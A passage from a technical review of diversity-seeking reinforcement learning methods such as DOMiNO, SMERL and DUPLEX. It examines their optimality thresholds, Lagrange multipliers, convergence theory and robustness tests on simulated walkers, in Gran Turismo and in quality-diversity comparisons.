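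### When a looser threshold gave less diversity

Zahavy and colleagues repeated the sweeps on the walking task, which requires the walker to move forwards. The constraint again worked across set sizes and ratios, but a lower α didn't always produce more diversity, which they list as a limitation of the method.

If a run with a looser threshold ends with less diversity, the optimiser has failed to find a more diverse set that the threshold allowed. The task itself can't be responsible, because a policy that earns at least 90% of the best value also earns at least 50%, so every set that passes at α = 0.9 also passes at α = 0.5. The best possible diversity score therefore can't fall as α falls. The estimate of v* can differ between runs, but this would break the argument for 0.9 and 0.5 only if the reference policy in the α = 0.5 run scored more than 1.8 times as much as the one in the α = 0.9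 run.

Zahavy and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the multiplier settles at the lowest weight on task reward that still satisfies the constraint, so each policy ends up almost exactly on its threshold. As α falls, the set of policies at or above the threshold grows, but the set exactly on it may not.

The three-action example shows that this can happen. The table gives the greatest distance between any two policies, first within the whole permitted region and then exactly on the threshold:

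| α | Anywhere in the permitted region | Exactly on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 1.41 | 1.30 |
| 0.7 | 1.41 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0 |

At α = 0.5, the only policy exactly on the threshold is "always C". Policies required to lie exactly on the threshold would all be identical, even though every policy satisfies the constraint at this α.

But a Lagrange multiplier doesn't confine policies in this way. It reduces the weight on task reward, and the diversity reward then moves the policy. With α = 0.5 and "always A" as the reference, a second policy that leans towards B moves to "always B", whose value of 0.9 is far above the threshold, and stays there even when the task weight is close to zero. Policies end up on the threshold only if the diversity reward pulls them below it.

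That is likely for the walker, because many unusual ways of moving earn little task reward, so greater diversity will often mean lower return. The sweeps also fit this account, since the return depended on α and hardly on set size. The first explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the same multiplier controlled the standing task, where lowering α did increase diversity.

As a second explanation, Zahavy and colleagues suggest that "half walking" is less stable than walking properly, so it may have fewer distinct forms. This doesn't explain the result on its own either, because the policies could still walk properly under the looser threshold.

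The explanations are more convincing together. Diversity can fall as α falls if training pulls policies down to the threshold and the walker has fewer distinct gaits at 50% of the best return than at 90%. Standing would avoid this drop if a walker can stand badly in many different ways.

Early training may also contribute to the drop, although the paper doesn't discuss this. With α = 0.5, a policy needs only half the reference policy's current return before the balance shifts towards diversity. It could settle into a clumsy movement before learning to walk, and later updates might not correct this. The drop could also be due to chance, since each setting had only five seeds and the paper doesn't discuss whether the drop is larger than the variation between them.

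Training a set of policies at α = 0.9, then lowering α to 0.5 and continuing training, would help separate these explanations. If diversity falls, training is moving the policies away from a more diverse set they had already reached. If diversity stays the same or rises, the poor result at 0.5 probably came from early training or chance.

Until someone runs that test, a user who can accept 50% of the best return shouldn't assume that α = 0.5 gives the most diverse set. It is safer to train at several ratios from 0.5 upwards and keep the most diverse set, since any set that meets its own threshold also meets the 50% requirement. The extra training runs offset some of the convenience of a self-adjusting multiplier.

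## What is proved about these methods, and what is only observed?

On the walking task, DOMiNO sometimes found less diversity under a looser threshold, even though that threshold allowed at least as much. No theorem rules this out, because the convergence result that DOMiNO borrows covers minimising a convex function of the occupancy measure, whereas DOMiNO maximises diversity. Zahavy and colleagues also say that their formulation guarantees near-optimal policies, but experiments are needed to tell whether training produces them.

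### The borrowed result

In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy and colleagues turn the minimisation of a convex function f into a game. Picture f as a bowl above the space of occupancy measures. For each slope λ, there is a highest flat plane with that slope that never rises above the bowl. Its height at d is

G(d, λ) = λ · d − f*(λ)

where f*(λ), the *Fenchel conjugate* of f, is the largest value of λ · y − f(y) over all y. At every point, a continuous convex function is as high as the highest of these planes, so

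min f(d) = min over d of max over λ of G(d, λ)

The "policy player" chooses d to make G small, and the "cost player" chooses λ to make it large. Once λ is fixed, f*(λ) is a constant, so the policy player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward −λ(s, a). Each round has three steps:

1. The cost player chooses λ using the occupancy measures from earlier rounds. DOMiNO's version of this step uses the gradient of f at their average.
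2. The policy player trains on the reward −λ, either until it finds the best policy or for a single update.
3. The algorithm includes the new occupancy measure in the average.

After K rounds, the algorithm returns the average occupancy measure, d̄.

In the three-action example, suppose f = ½‖d‖², which is lowest when a policy takes each action a third of the time. The gradient of f is d, so the reward for an action is minus its share of the past rounds. If the first policy always takes A, the rewards become −1 for A and 0 for B and C. The next policy can always take B, and the one after always takes C. The average is then (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is the optimum. A fourth round moves it to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), but each further round changes the average less, and after 100 rounds f is within 0.0001 of its minimum.

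The proof uses *regret*, which is how much better a player would have done per round with the best fixed choice, judged afterwards. If the policy player's regret is at most ε and the cost player's is at most δ, then

f(d̄) − δ ≤ average of G over the rounds ≤ min f + ε

The right-hand inequality holds because no plane rises above f, so G would never have exceeded min f if the policy player had chosen the optimal d in every round. The left-hand inequality holds because G is linear in d, so the best fixed λ would have given an average G equal to the height of the highest plane at d̄, which is f(d̄) when f is convex. Together, the inequalities imply that f(d̄) is within ε + δ of the minimum. With standard algorithms, both regrets shrink in proportion to 1/√K, so halving the error bound takes four times as many rounds.

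The theorem applies to problems with finitely many states and actions. Zahavy and colleagues' estimates of how much experience the method needs also assume a cost player with a known regret bound, although in practice it has to estimate the occupancy measures from samples. They present the use of neural networks as a heuristic.

### Why the proof doesn't cover diversity

Maximising a diversity F is the same as minimising −F. When F is a squared distance, −F is concave (dome-shaped), and the highest planes that stay below it touch it only at the edges of the region. With "always A" as the first policy and F = ½‖ψ − ψ_A‖², −F is 0 at "always A", −1 at "always B" and −0.25 halfway between them. At the halfway point, the highest plane that stays below −F has a height of only −0.5. The best fixed λ therefore no longer achieves a value of f(d̄), and the left-hand inequality in the proof fails.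 The game still gives a limit on how diverse a policy could be, but no guarantee of how close the policies come to it.

An algorithm can also stop at a poor local optimum. Suppose α is 0.6 and the first policy is "always A". "Always B" gives F = 1, the highest possible. A policy that takes B a quarter of the time and C three quarters of the time gives F = 0.81, and its value is 0.6, exactly at the threshold. Every small change to this policy that keeps its value at or above the threshold lowers F. An algorithm that improves diversity in small steps would stop there, with less diversity and less task reward than "always B".

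The full repulsive objective is even harder because it takes the minimum of several squared distances for each policy, so it is neither convex nor concave in general.

Zahavy and colleagues' DOMiNO paper acknowledges that its diversity objectives are not convex problems and reports testing convex methods on them empirically. It points out that such methods also work well for deep neural networks, which aren't convex either. This is a fair reason to try the approach, but not a basis for predicting which tasks it will work on.

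The threshold adds a third player, who chooses the multiplier μ. For convex objectives and constraints, Zahavy and colleagues showed that one cost player can choose both λ and μ, which keeps the problem a two-player game. They mentioned the three-player version but left its analysis for later. DOMiNO uses the three-player version and lacks a proof, because its objective isn't convex and neither their paper nor the DOMiNO paper analyses that version even for convex objectives.

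### The duality gap at α = 0.95

The three-action example shows how a multiplier can fail even when every calculation is exact. Let α be 0.95, with "always A" as the first policy. The best second policy is again the even mixture of A and B, which has F = 0.25 and lies exactly on the threshold. For a fixed μ, the Lagrangian is

½ ‖ψ − ψ_A‖² + μ · (v − 0.95)

"Always A" has no diversity and a margin of 0.05, so it scores 0.05μ. "Always B" has a diversity of 1 and misses the threshold by 0.05, so it scores 1 − 0.05μ. The even mixture scores 0.25 whatever the value of μ, because its margin is zero. "Always C" scores 1 − 0.45μ, which is never better than "always B".

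| μ | Always A | Half A, half B | Always B | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

For every μ, the highest score is an upper limit on the diversity of any policy that meets the threshold. The lowest such limit is 0.5, at μ = 10, but the best single policy that meets the threshold mixes the actions and has a diversity of only 0.25. The difference between the two is the *duality gap*. Tossing a coin to choose "always A" or "always B" would give an average diversity of 0.5, because the two policies have diversities of 0 and 1.

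The correct policy never has the highest score, so an algorithm that finds the best policy for each μ never returns it. Suppose μ starts at 10.02 and the multiplier's step size is 1. The best policy is "always A", which exceeds the threshold by 0.05 and lowers μ to 9.97. The best policy is then "always B", which misses the threshold by 0.05 and raises μ back to 10.02, and the cycle repeats forever. A user who stops training gets either a copy of the first policy or one that breaks the constraint.

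In this case, the average over the cycle happens to be the correct mixture. But averaging can do harm, because an even mixture of "always B" and "always C" is closer to "always A" than either of them is.

DOMiNO differs from this exact procedure in ways that may reduce the problem. It computes the diversity reward from slowly updated running averages, so the reward hardly changes when the policy does. If the average features stay at (0.5, 0.5, 0), the diversity reward is −0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. Adding ten times the task reward gives 9.5, 9.5 and 5. The even mixture then ties with "always A" and "always B" instead of scoring half as much, and the bonus for random actions makes the mixture the best of the three.

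That bonus would be too weak without the slow averages. The even mixture is the best policy under the exact Lagrangian only if the bonus's weight is at least 0.5. DOMiNO's weight is 0.01, which corresponds to about 0.11 here because the bounded form of the reward divides the other terms by 11.

Gradual policy updates also help. A neural network that changes a little at a time passes through the mixtures between A and B, whereas an exact best response jumps between always taking A and always taking B. But the balance is easily upset. If the policy drifts to taking B 60% of the time and the averages catch up, the multiplier needed for balance rises from 10 to 12. The multiplier does rise, because the policy's value has fallen to 0.94, but it has to do so before the policy drifts further. Slow averages give it more time. Gradual updates and slow averages may explain why DOMiNO's results on the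 standing task varied smoothly with α, but nobody has proved that they work in general.

Diverse Successive Policies largely avoids the gap. The earlier policies are finished when a new one trains, so the "average" and "minimum" rewards are both fixed in each state. The diversity objective and the constraint are then linear in the occupancy measure, and Girstl and colleagues note that ordinary constrained MDPs have no duality gap, citing a 2019 proof by Santiago Paternain and colleagues. The 2021 method therefore has better theoretical support than its successor, but only for one policy at a time, not for the diversity of the whole set.

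### Average behaviour and the final policy

Even without a duality gap, the policy may keep changing for as long as training runs. *Average-iterate convergence* means that the average of all the policies so far approaches a solution, while *last-iterate convergence* means that the current policy does. In the even-visits example, the average approaches a probability of one third for each action, but each individual policy takes one action every time.

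The borrowed result applies to the average occupancy measure of the networks produced during training, whereas users normally keep only the final network. Averaging the networks' weights doesn't average their behaviour. Storing the old networks and picking one at random for each episode would reproduce the average occupancy measure, but this would be an odd solution when the goal is diversity, because the resulting policy might stand on one leg in some episodes and on two in others.

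The distinction also limits what follows from the absence of a duality gap. Girstl and colleagues write that having no gap guarantees convergence to the optimal policy with infinite data. However, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) explain in *ReLOAD* that standard gradient methods for constrained MDPs guarantee this convergence only for the average.

Their simplest illustration is a game in which one player chooses x to make x · y small and the other chooses y to make it large. The solution is (0, 0). If the players start at (1, 0) and follow their gradients with a step size of 0.1, they first move to (1, 0.1). Each step increases their distance from the solution by about 0.5%, so they spiral outwards.

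Moskovitz and colleagues fix this with "optimistic" updates, which double the current gradient and subtract the previous one. This extrapolates the latest change in the gradient, which bends the path inwards. They prove last-iterate convergence for games that are convex for one player and concave for the other, including constrained MDPs with linear objectives and constraints. They also prove that in some of these games, optimistic updates by only one player aren't enough. Methods that stabilise only the multiplier may therefore fail, although the result doesn't show that all of them do.

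The same paper shows this problem on a simulated walker that had to walk while keeping its body below a height limit. The learning curves looked stable when averaged over several random seeds, but a single run swung between walking normally, which ignored the limit, and lying on the ground, which satisfied it without walking. Training often ended at one of these extremes. The swings were not a problem at the highest and lowest limits, where one reward dominated and the task was close to an ordinary one.

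This matters for DOMiNO because it uses a multiplier on the same simulated body, and its plots of return against diversity combine five seeds. The confidence intervals should be wide if whole runs swung between extremes, but the average return could look steady if the ten policies within a run swung at different times. Plotting each policy's return during a single run would show whether this happens.

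The proof in *ReLOAD* relies on optimistic updates, which neither Diverse Successive Policies nor DOMiNO uses. With such updates, the proof would apply to the separate problems in Diverse Successive Policies, at least with a finite table of states, but not to DOMiNO, because its objective is non-convex.

Neural networks weaken the theory even when the objective is linear. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, study learning from a fixed dataset. They look for a *saddle point*, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. When the players can use only a limited family of functions, some saddle points are "spurious", meaning that the policy isn't optimal. This can happen even if the family contains an optimal policy's occupancy measure, because it may lack the function one player needs to expose flaws in the other's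 choice.

Ko and colleagues rule out spurious saddle points by requiring, among other things, that the function family can represent the value function of every policy. Under this condition, and if the recordings cover an optimal policy's behaviour, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy that nearly meets the constraints. The number of recorded steps it needs grows roughly as 1/ε² for an error of ε. The result is for ordinary task rewards, so it doesn't extend to a squared distance between policies.

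### Do the policies meet the threshold in practice?

Zahavy and colleagues list guaranteed near-optimality as an advantage of the constrained formulation in both the 2021 paper and the DOMiNO paper. The guarantee holds for an exact solution, since a policy below the threshold can't solve the constrained problem, but it doesn't cover the policy that training returns.

The 2021 results include a counterexample, the one walker policy that missed the 90% threshold. But in the checklist at the end of the same paper, Zahavy and colleagues say the constraint held in all eight trials. These statements contradict each other if they refer to the same policies.

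If the count covers one set of eight policies for each of the two walker tasks, and the first policy in each set is the reference, 13 of the 14 constrained policies passed, which is still a good record. The paper's text doesn't report how far short the other one fell. The checklist also describes the trials as independent, but each policy's diversity reward depended on the earlier policies, and its threshold depended on the best value found so far.

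The estimate of v* is fixed while a policy trains, but the 2021 method raises it whenever a finished policy beats it, so a policy that passed the threshold could later miss it. For example, if the reference policy scores 950, the threshold is 855, and a second policy scoring 870 passes. If the third policy then scores 1000, the threshold rises to 900 and the second policy fails. The paper doesn't say whether this explains the actual miss.

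The evidence for DOMiNO is broader. In the sweeps by Zahavy and colleagues, returns followed α on both walker tasks, which is strong evidence that the multiplier steers a set of policies towards the requested performance. It is weaker evidence that every policy meets the threshold, because nine policies scoring 910 and one scoring 810 would still average 900. The paper also shows individual scores for sets of ten policies on several tasks, but its text doesn't give the fraction that met the threshold over all the runs.

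The constraint applies to a policy's average return, not to each episode. If that average is almost exactly at the threshold and the policy's returns vary symmetrically around it, about half of the episodes fall below the threshold. A user who needs a return of at least 900 in nearly every episode would have to set the threshold higher or constrain something other than the average.

Checking directly whether a policy is near-optimal takes little compute compared with training. If a policy's returns have a standard deviation of 50, 100 new episodes give its average with a standard error of 5. An average of 915 would be three standard errors above a threshold of 900. The user can discard any policy that fails, and this never reduces the distance between a remaining policy and its nearest neighbour. The check needs a good estimate of v*, but it doesn't depend on a convergence proof.

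## Do the policy sets cope better with changed bodies and environments?

The threshold applies only to the training environment, but people most often want a set of policies because one of them may still work after a leg breaks or an obstacle appears. Kumar and colleagues worked out when this should happen and tested it with SMERL. Zahavy and colleagues later ran similar tests with DOMiNO.

### Which changes a near-optimal set can handle

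SMERL's theory assumes that someone picks the best policy in the set for each changed environment. A good set is one with a high return even in the worst of these environments. A changed environment has the same states and actions as the original, but its rewards or transition probabilities may differ. It belongs to the *robustness set* if its own best policy meets two conditions:

1. In the original environment, the policy's return is within ε of the best.
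2. The policy produces the same trajectories, with the same probabilities, in both environments.

Kumar and colleagues give the example of someone walking through a forest when the shortest path becomes blocked. A slightly longer path was already nearly as good, and the obstacle doesn't affect it, so both conditions hold.

In the three-action example, an ε of 0.1 corresponds to α = 0.9. If A's reward drops to 0.3, "always B" becomes the best policy. Its original value was 0.9, so the theory covers this change. If the rewards for A and B both drop to 0.3, the best policy is "always C", whose original value of 0.5 was well below the 0.9 threshold. A policy that met the threshold can take C at most a fifth of the time, so its value is now at most 0.34, compared with 0.5 for "always C".

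The first condition implies that every environment in the robustness set has a best policy that was near-optimal in the original environment. Kumar and colleagues also show the converse, that every near-optimal policy without random actions is the best policy for some environment in the set. One such environment keeps the original transition probabilities and gives a reward of 1 for the actions that policy takes and 0 for all others. A set containing all these near-optimal policies would therefore include a best policy for every environment the theory covers.

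The theorem linking this goal to SMERL's objective requires at least as many policies as there are near-optimal ones without random actions, which is more than any practical set contains. Its proof also assumes that the environment isn't random. A problem with 20 states and two actions has about a million policies without random actions, so even if only 1% are near-optimal, the set needs about 10,000. SMERL trained five for each simulated body. Kumar and colleagues point out that choosing a smaller set would require a measure of distance between trajectories. DOMiNO's distance between successor features could serve this purpose, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

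The second condition is also strict. A force on a joint pushes the body whatever the policy does, and a policy that cancelled the push would move differently in the original environment, where there is no push. Kumar and colleagues treat small forces as satisfying both conditions, but this can only be approximately true. The theory fits obstacles that a policy can avoid, or broken motors that it never uses, much better than it fits changes in gravity or leg length.

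They checked the first condition by pushing a simulated walker with forces of different sizes. SMERL did worse when the best policy under a given force had a lower return in the original environment. This agrees with the theory but isn't a strong test of it, because a stronger push makes the task harder for any method.

### SMERL's tests

The tests used three simulated bodies. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, had to reach a goal, while the walker and the one-legged hopper had to move forwards at a target speed. Kumar and colleagues trained the policies without any disturbance and then changed the environment in three ways:

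- They put an obstacle in the body's path and varied its height.
- They applied a force to one joint for a few steps near the start of the episode and varied its strength.
- They switched off some of the motors, four for the cheetah and two for each of the other bodies, for up to 100 steps.

In each changed environment, SMERL's five policies ran for one episode each. The one with the highest return then ran five more times, and its average return over those five runs was the score. Five policies trained without a diversity reward were tested the same way. The comparison also included a single ordinary policy and Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), which trains one policy against an adversary that pushes the body.

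In all nine combinations of body and change, SMERL did at least as well as the single ordinary policy and the five ordinary policies. Its returns also fell as the changes grew, but less steeply than theirs. Under the largest changes, every method failed on most tests. RARL coped better with forces and motor failures than the single ordinary policy but worse with obstacles, even though it had five times as much training experience.

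These results come from three training runs per method. The shaded bands in the plots extend half a standard deviation on each side of the mean, which is less than one standard error (0.58 standard deviations with three runs), so small gaps between curves are weak evidence of a real difference. Kumar and colleagues also chose the settings for SMERL and the competing methods by checking how the cheetah coped with an obstacle of height 0.2, so the obstacle test was not entirely new to any of them.

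Having several policies to choose from can help because the best policy can change when a force is applied. In one training run, the cheetah's policy 5 was the best without a force, with a return of −72, and policy 3 was the worst, with −133. Under a force of 500, policy 3 was the best, with −284, while policies 1, 2, 4 and 5 scored −869, −528, −1196 and −670.

Policy 3 had missed the 10% margin, according to the rough estimate of −80 used earlier. The best policy at every reported force from 300 upwards was one of the three that missed it. Strictly enforcing the threshold would have excluded the policies that later proved most useful in this run. For the hopper, however, policies within the margin were enough. Under the strongest reported force, the policy that scored best without the force fell from 664 to 191, while another went from 631 to 635.

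All these figures come from a single training run, and some look noisy. For example, one walker policy scored 19 under a force of 50 but 514 under a force of 70. The cheetah's obstacle test also provides little evidence about the value of having several policies to choose from, because policy 5 was the best at every reported height and its return barely changed.

### DOMiNO's tests

Zahavy and colleagues tested sets of ten policies on the walker's standing and walking tasks under five kinds of change. Four, taken from an existing benchmark, altered the body's geometry or physics. The fifth imitated SMERL's motor-failure test by repeatedly switching off the first two joints, starting at step 10 and again every 50 steps.

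They call the procedure *k-shot adaptation*, though the policies themselves don't learn anything new. For each change, it works as follows:

1. Each of the ten policies runs for k = 10 episodes, which makes 100 trials in total.
2. The policy with the highest average return runs for 40 more episodes.
3. The average return over those 40 episodes, divided by the return of a single ordinary policy in the same changed environment, is the score.

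The second step needs fresh episodes because the best of ten noisy averages tends to be an overestimate. Zahavy and colleagues repeated the whole test for 20 training runs, compared with three in the SMERL paper. They chose each method's settings from its results in the unchanged environment, so the settings were not tuned to the changed ones.

Under small changes, DOMiNO did about as well as the single policy. Under large ones, its return was 1.5 to 2 times as high. Because a ratio can exaggerate a gain when both returns are low, the paper also plots the returns themselves. They fell for every method as the changes grew, but more slowly for DOMiNO.

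Ten policies trained without a diversity reward did no better than one. They had the same 100 trials as DOMiNO's set, so more attempts don't explain DOMiNO's advantage. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that ordinary training finds the same policy ten times. In the SMERL paper, by contrast, five ordinary policies beat one in every test except the cheetah with an obstacle. The two papers used different simulators and learning algorithms, and SMERL's algorithm gives more weight to random actions, which might have made its ordinary policies more varied.

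The advantage over SMERL is much less clear. In the main comparison, SMERL used a diversity weight c_d of 0.5, the best choice in the unchanged environment, and couldn't match DOMiNO across all the tests. But in the appendix, SMERL with c_d = 1 did about as well as DOMiNO. Zahavy and colleagues find this reasonable, since both methods aim to solve the same constrained problem. A user who didn't know how the environment would change would have had no reason to choose 1, so DOMiNO still has the practical advantage of one fewer setting. However, the results don't show that a Lagrange multiplier produces more robust policies than a well-tuned switch like SMERL's. Fixed weights did worse than both methods over much of the range tested.

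Zahavy and colleagues also varied the total number of trials. More trials helped, but most of the gain came early, and about 30 trials, or three per policy, were enough for the set to beat the single policy.

The BipedalWalker tests changed the body and the ground more drastically. Each leg consists of two rectangles, and the test multiplied the width and length of every rectangle by a random factor. At the largest setting, each factor ranged from 0.65 to 1.35, so the two legs could have quite different lengths. Separate tests added stumps, pits or stairs to the ground, which was flat during training. For each type and size of change, Zahavy and colleagues sampled 30 random versions. They tried each policy for ten episodes, then scored the best one over 30 more.

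Performance fell gradually as the legs became more distorted, and it fell less with DOMiNO than without diversity. Obstacles on the ground caused a much sharper drop. Diversity still helped with stumps and pits but made little difference on stairs.

SMERL's theory suggests why stairs were so hard. A good way of climbing them probably earns little reward on flat ground, so a near-optimal set is unlikely to contain it. DOMiNO permitted a 30% loss of reward on this task, but that might not have been enough to include such a policy.

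### A comparison from outside DeepMind

Grillotti and colleagues used DOMiNO and SMERL as baselines for their method, Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic (QDAC), which trains a single policy to match any of a range of targets for its average features. A second version, QDAC-MB, also learns a model of the environment and trains on episodes simulated with that model.

Grillotti and colleagues mainly measured how closely a policy matched its targets and how much reward it earned while doing so. DOMiNO and SMERL don't take targets, so they compared these two methods with QDAC mainly on five adaptation tests, with ten training runs per method. In four of the tests, they tried all of a method's behaviours in the changed environment and kept the best. In the fifth, a second program used reinforcement learning to learn which behaviour to use at each moment to get around a wall. They also included three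 evolutionary quality-diversity methods, PPGA, DCG-ME and QD-PG. All the bodies earned reward for moving forwards quickly while using little energy.

| Body and change | Main result |
|---|---|
| Humanoid, hurdles up to 50 cm high | QDAC-MB clearly ahead of the other methods |
| Humanoid, left knee losing up to 100% of its power | PPGA ahead of QDAC, which still scored over 5,000 with no power in the knee |
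| Four-legged "ant", gravity from 0.5 to 3 times normal | PPGA and DOMiNO slightly ahead of QDAC-MB; QDAC did not adapt |
| Walker, friction from 0 to 5 times normal | PPGA and DCG-ME slightly ahead of QDAC, which beat the rest |
| Ant, wall in the way | QDAC clearly ahead of the other methods |

DOMiNO did well with changed gravity but did worse than at least one version of QDAC in the hurdles, friction and wall tests. These results are weaker evidence about DOMiNO if the tests didn't suit it.

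QDAC was well suited to the hurdles because the feature for this test was the height of the lower foot, so changing the target was enough to request a higher jump. A gait that clears 50 cm is probably slow or tiring on flat ground, and DOMiNO's threshold would then exclude it. QDAC has no such threshold, so it can learn behaviours that earn little reward in training but are useful later. QDAC had a similar advantage with the wall. It could move around the wall by taking a sideways velocity as its target, while DOMiNO's policies all had to make good progress forwards.

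The selection procedure favoured methods with many behaviours because it didn't penalise extra trials. If each behaviour has an independent 5% chance of coping with a change, the chance that at least one works is 40% in a set of ten and more than 99% in a set of 100. DOMiNO trains a fixed number of policies, whereas QDAC can take any target within a continuous range. A limit of 30 trials, which was enough for DOMiNO, would have made the comparison more informative.

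However, accepting a target can't be the whole explanation. PPGA keeps an archive of separate policies instead of taking targets, and it outperformed QDAC in three of the five tests. The range of behaviours available may matter more than how a user asks for them.

The results also depend on how Grillotti and colleagues implemented the baselines. They tuned DOMiNO for their tasks, starting from the settings in the DOMiNO paper, which seems fair. Their SMERL differed more from the original because it learned a continuous range of behaviours instead of five separate policies. The comparison is good evidence that DOMiNO isn't the best choice for every kind of change, but it doesn't separate the effect of the near-optimality threshold from the effect of having fewer policies.

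### What choosing by trial costs

The scores for DOMiNO and SMERL exclude the trials used to choose a policy. Suppose that after a change, one of ten policies has a return of 800, the other nine have 300, and a single ordinary policy has 400. The ratio in DOMiNO's test would be 2. But the 100 trials average only 350, so over the trials and the 40 episodes that follow, the set averages 479, or 1.2 times the single policy's return. With 30 trials instead of 100, the ratio is 1.5. If the other nine policies have a return of 100 instead of 300, the ratio with 100 trials is 0.88, so the set does worse overall than the single policy.

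A robot that will work for months in its new condition has plenty of time for this, but one that needs to finish a short job may be better off keeping its usual policy.

Fewer trials make a wrong choice more likely. Suppose the two best policies average 800 and 700, and the returns of each vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 150. If the returns are roughly normally distributed, choosing the policy with the higher average return gives the wrong one about 32% of the time after one trial each, 21% after three and 7% after ten. SMERL's tests used one trial per policy, which is enough when only one policy stays upright, but not when several perform almost equally well. A wrong choice between similar policies also reduces the return less, which may be why DOMiNO's results improved so little beyond about 30 trials.

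Cully and colleagues' damaged robot typically needed only about eight trials, because it used each result to choose the next gait. DOMiNO's procedure gives every policy the same number of trials, even one that has fallen over several times. Dropping such policies early would be an easy improvement. Another would be to try the reference policy first and test the others only if its return has dropped, since DOMiNO gained nothing under small changes. Kumar and colleagues suggest replacing one-by-one trials with a more sophisticated search, such as gradient-based optimisation.

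Trials on a real robot also require conditions that a simulator provides automatically. The robot has to return to a similar starting position each time, and the environment has to stay the same long enough for the results to remain valid. The robot also has to measure its own reward. A simulator gives the exact height of a walker's torso, but a real robot with a damaged sensor may not be able to determine which policy is doing best.

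Safety is a more serious problem. The threshold does not guarantee a policy's return after a change, so a policy that scored 95% of the best value in training may make a robot with a broken motor fall on its first step. A fall in simulation lowers the reward, but on a real robot it can cause further damage or injure someone, and trying ten policies means taking that risk up to ten times. A simulator could rule out the most dangerous policies beforehand, but only if someone has worked out what broke and can reproduce it.

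Sometimes a robot has no chance to try out different policies. If a motor fails while it is carrying a load down a staircase, the next few steps decide the outcome. DOMiNO and SMERL both choose a policy at the start of an episode and keep it until the end, so their tests don't show whether switching partway through would work. A policy trained to stand on one leg might not recover from the position in which another policy left the body. When there is no time to experiment, it makes more sense to train a single policy under many disturbances, as RARL does, although RARL's poor results with obstacles show that this protects mainly against the kinds of disturbance used in training.

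## How have the methods fared in car racing, on quadruped robots and with recorded data?

DOMiNO's tests used simulated bodies with one task each. Later researchers applied the idea to a racing game, chess, a four-legged robot and recorded data. Each group changed the threshold or how training enforces it.

### Driving styles in Gran Turismo

In *Discovering Creative Behaviors through DUPLEX*, Leon, Riccio and colleagues (2024) trained sets of ten drivers for Gran Turismo 7, a car-racing game with realistic physics. They wanted the drivers in each set to complete fast laps but differ in style. The features were the brake, throttle and steering inputs, the angles of the wheels and the distances to the edges of the track.

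They tried a Lagrange multiplier and found that it worked poorly in the game. By default, their method, DUPLEX, keeps the weights on task reward and diversity reward fixed and changes the size of the diversity reward instead. It multiplies DOMiNO's repulsive reward by two numbers, a scale χ and a gate g:

diversity reward = g · χ · φ · (ψᵢ − ψ_{j*})

The scale keeps the diversity reward in proportion to the task reward. It drifts slowly towards

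χ = (1 − α) · |average task value / average diversity value|

If the policies average 100 in task reward and 400 in raw diversity reward, an α of 0.88 gives χ = 0.12 · 100/400 = 0.03, so the scaled diversity reward averages 12. In this formula, α sets the amount of scaled diversity reward per unit of task reward, not a minimum value.

The gate shrinks the diversity reward when a policy's value v falls well below the reference policy's value v̂:

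g = σ(5 · (v − βv̂)/|v̂|)

The user chooses β, the fraction of the reference value at which the gate is half open. The table gives g for three choices:

| Policy's value, as a share of the reference value | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.54 |

Leon and colleagues used a soft threshold of β = 0.97 for the game. A policy at 90% of the reference value still receives about three quarters of the diversity reward it would receive at 100%. DUPLEX therefore works much like SMERL with a softer switch. While a policy fails, the gate can only remove the diversity reward, whereas a multiplier can raise the weight on the task.

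The test was a time trial on one track. DUPLEX and DOMiNO used the same learning algorithm, and each run took at least seven days, with ten PlayStation 4 consoles collecting experience. Over three runs, only DUPLEX produced drivers that were both fast and different from one another. With β = 0, DUPLEX's most diverse policies each failed to finish the lap in a different way. This is expected from the first column of the table, since even a policy worth nothing keeps half of its diversity reward.

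DOMiNO's policies all drove similarly, even with α = 0.01. Leon and colleagues argue that Lagrange multipliers and Van der Waals forces can limit diversity in complex environments, where an unusual behaviour needs a lot of exploration before it earns a satisfactory return. Braun and colleagues raise a similar concern about exploration in robot manipulation.

The result at α = 0.01 suggests that the threshold wasn't the obstacle. A policy that can drive at all should be far above 1% of the best value, so its multiplier should keep falling until diversity has nearly all the weight. Either the multiplier fell too slowly, or the diversity reward was too weak to separate policies that started almost identical. DUPLEX's scale χ would help with a weak reward, because it grows when the raw diversity reward is small. Adding χ to DOMiNO while keeping its multiplier would test whether the weak reward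 was the problem.

Three runs is a small sample, and the charts of lap times and of how many policies finish show only the most competitive agent for each method. Different lap times are weak evidence of different driving styles, since one driver may just be worse than another. The distances between the drivers' features are better evidence. Sony's code and data are proprietary, so outside researchers can't easily check how well the DOMiNO baseline was tuned.

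### Many tasks and gravities at once

The same paper compares the methods on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged body, with five runs per setting. DUPLEX traded off return and diversity better than DOMiNO at several optimality ratios and target distances. The multiplier is optional in DUPLEX, and the published settings include a learning rate for it on the simulated bodies but not for Gran Turismo. It may therefore have been active on Walker2D, in which case the gain came from adding the scale and the gate to it, and the comparison does not show that DUPLEX can work without a multiplier.

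In a harder test, Leon and colleagues trained one network for many *contexts*, on both Walker2D and a four-legged "ant". Each context sets the strength of gravity and a height that the body must stay below or rise above. Gravity ranged from 6 to 15 metres per second squared during training (Earth's is about 9.8). DOMiNO's usual running averages are impractical here, because every policy would need a separate average for every context. DUPLEX instead predicts discounted successor features with its *critic*, the network that also predicts future reward. A variant of DOMiNO does this too, but Leon and colleagues describe it as unstable.

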